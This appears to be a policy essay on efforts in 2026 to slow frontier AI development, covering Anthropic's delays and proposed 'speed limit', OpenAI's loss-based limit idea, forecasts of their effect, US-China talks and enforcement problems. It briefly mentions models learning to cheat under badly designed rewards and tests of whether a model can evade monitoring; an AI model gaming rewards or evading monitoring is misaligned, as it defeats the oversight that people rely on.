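A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at first count (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the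 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter committed none of them to anything. OpenAI endorsed it, but only on the ground that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter may still have mattered, as an honest remark does in the emperor's dilemma, because employees who had kept their doubts to themselves learned that more than a thousand colleagues, including some of their bosses, shared them.

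In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

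Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also backed Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Altman's reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes the others to copy it. Amodei says Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

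The evaluators got less access than Amodei had promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting them in but found that neither had given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

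### Six weeks and fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed a law that would include a "speed limit". A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Amodei also announced two voluntary measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

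Forecasters soon estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) reported the median results of the AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
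|---|---|---|
| **Six-week delay to one pretraining run** | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | No estimate |
| **14-day wait for every new model** | Automated AI research: 2 weeks; nearly all office work: 4 weeks | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| **60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days)** | Automated AI research: 2 months; nearly all office work: 3.5 to 5 months | Superintelligence: 126 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving methods and existing models, so the new model starts from a better position in January. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new generation of models, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only a little worse. Both sets of estimates rest on the same model of how AI speeds up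 its own development, so they don't confirm each other.

In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and only if the law bound every leading company. The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If the most dangerous stretch takes six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

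Outsiders also can't check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Some indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic did move the date. It had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and a company that lies in a prospectus can face legal penalties. But those penalties apply to false statements, so Anthropic wouldn't incur them by changing its mind next time. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay, and which research counts as safety work that may use a new model immediately.

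During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### A limit that companies could measure

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asked every leading company to make the same commitment. They set no numerical limit and named nobody to enforce the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details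 would matter a lot.

They did suggest one measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers often express it as the model's "loss", which falls as the predictions improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

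On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but doubted that they could serve as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and this can make it far more capable without changing the loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models.

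| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the company and a delay before internal use.

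Weighing several kinds of evidence seems more accurate than relying on a single number, but it is harder to turn into a promise. Two rivals can compare a single number and agree on whether one of them has exceeded a limit. If they weigh five kinds of evidence, either can honestly believe it has kept its word while the other thinks it has cheated.

### What the United States and China have agreed

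The US and Chinese governments have put very little in writing. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published statements that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement after the talks included that agreement.

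None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A hotline may prevent a panic after an accident, and neither side has to give anything up to have one. Either government can later deny or reinterpret an agreement that exists only in one official's account of a conversation.

Both governments reacted coldly to Amodei's call in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

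### What commits companies and governments to racing

Companies have also made commitments that push them to go faster, and these are often much harder to undo than their safety pledges. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's planned spending on data centers at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development. As in a war of attrition, a company's future bills can be a reason to continue, though the money it has already spent is not.

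Suppose a company earns 50 a year if it keeps releasing better models and 35 if it stops improving them. A one-year pause costs it 15. If it owes 40 a year in rent and interest on its data centers, the pause leaves it 5 short, and it may not survive. Its rivals can see these debts and will doubt any promise it makes to stop. But a company that stops training new models can still use its data centers to run the old ones or do safety research, so a pause in training is much easier to afford than a halt to all AI work.

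Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose rather than simply put investors first. OpenAI took the same form in October 2025. To get the attorneys general of Delaware and California to approve the change, it accepted that its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. State officials can enforce that condition, so it binds OpenAI more tightly than the charter does.

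The need to raise money is a stronger pressure. A company that falls behind may find that nobody will finance its next model, whatever its directors are allowed to consider. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The warning gives the company some legal protection if it does slow down, since shareholders knew of the possibility when they bought.

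Public talk of a race that must be won can also bind leaders. A president who has told voters that the winner takes everything will find it harder to explain an agreement to stop trying to win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Such talk also lowers each side's trust that the other would keep an agreement, and in a Stag Hunt, low trust alone can prevent one.

Leaders don't always believe this talk, and some of it came after the decision to race. Musk explained his return to AI in 2025 by saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that OpenAI's founders didn't give fear of China as their reason when they started the company, though AI researchers often give it now. If the argument came later, it justifies the race more than it causes it, and leaders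 could drop the argument more easily than cancel a debt. Trump rejected a slowdown in September but was discussing limits on military AI with Xi two months later.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to keep others out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules in one's own favor. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the leading company decide how everyone should slow down.

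Even a sincerely proposed rule can protect the leading companies as well as the public. Suppose testing, evaluators and waiting periods cost a company $50 million a year. That is less than a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering, but 10% of the money of a newcomer with $500 million. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small firms, but not one trying to catch up. In the models where adding firms makes the race more reckless, keeping newcomers out would have a benefit as well as a drawback. A government that accepted this argument would have to watch the remaining companies more closely.

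Critics have better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico revealed in October 2026. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Lawmakers should give a company's draft bills more weight than its essays.

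It is unclear from Anthropic's share price whether the delay hurt the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

### Whether restraint hands over the lead

The opposite complaint is that a careful company or country that slows down alone lets a less careful one win. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause, and Amodei still opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's experience is mildly reassuring. It held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, which Amodei said probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead, but in September Karpf still described Anthropic as the company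 in front.

For countries, how far a promise binds depends on how much the follower's progress relies on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months on public release dates, and by perhaps two months more counting unreleased American models. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training materials once they get cheaper. Without American models to learn from, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

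If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to copy from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. These estimates rest on little evidence about how much Chinese companies gain by copying. They are also of little use for judging a long slowdown, because even a 14-month lead would eventually run out. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States should therefore pause soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

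Holding back models from release also widens the gap between what a company has and what outsiders can see, without slowing research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer capabilities stay hidden, the harder it is for rivals to trust each other to pace themselves. A country that delayed releases to protect its lead would need inspectors inside its companies to make up for the reduced visibility.

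### How to make the promises hold

A California law in force since January 2026 makes some promises legally binding. Large developers of the most powerful AI must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the legally binding document need not be the stricter one. Heavier fines would give companies more reason to promise less, unless the law also set minimum standards.

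Of all the promises made in 2026, the waiting period would be the easiest to enforce. It has a start and an end, and an evaluator could use computer records to check which projects had used the new model. But the penalty would have to be large. Suppose using a model two weeks early is worth $200 million to a company and an evaluator has an even chance of noticing. The company would need to lose more than $400 million if caught, which is over 400 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Anthropic could bind itself now by depositing that much with a third party and letting METR decide whether it had kept its promise. As with Schelling's house buyer, the third party must be one that would never agree to return the money if the promise were broken.

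Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. At present, companies invite the evaluators, decide what they see, and could withdraw their access if they are too critical. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as the model, have legal powers to demand documents. Giving AI evaluators the same powers would expose valuable secrets to more people, any of whom could leak them. Congress would also have to act first, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

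Some want to rely on the courts instead. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that AI companies should stay liable for the harm they cause even if they obey every safety rule, but that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the company would have had too little reason to be careful.

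A promise to slow down if rivals do the same could hold without a new regulator, but Anthropic's version was too demanding because it required every rival to join. If Anthropic has five rivals and each is independently 80% likely to join, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. A pledge that required any four to join would have a 74% chance of taking effect. But a fifth that stayed out could then pull ahead, so the others would need a right to withdraw if it came too close.

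Companies that agreed to slow down together would also risk breaking American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" for companies and says they will need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, and Congress can exempt a plan from the law. Either kind of permission would have to be limited to specific safety measures, because companies allowed to delay their products together could use the same meetings to keep prices high.

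No court can enforce a promise between countries, so each side has to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. Lifland favors limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because people will always dispute whether a model is safe enough. Dasdan argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, and inspectors can't easily tell which purpose a system is serving. Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as a warning. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But countries already at war have far less reason to hold back than the United States and China do.

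Inspectors could start with large data centers, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But according to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model above that threshold. A treaty limiting computing power would need a threshold well below 10²⁶ to cover these models, and inspectors would then have to visit many more data centers, including some whose owners are not in the race.
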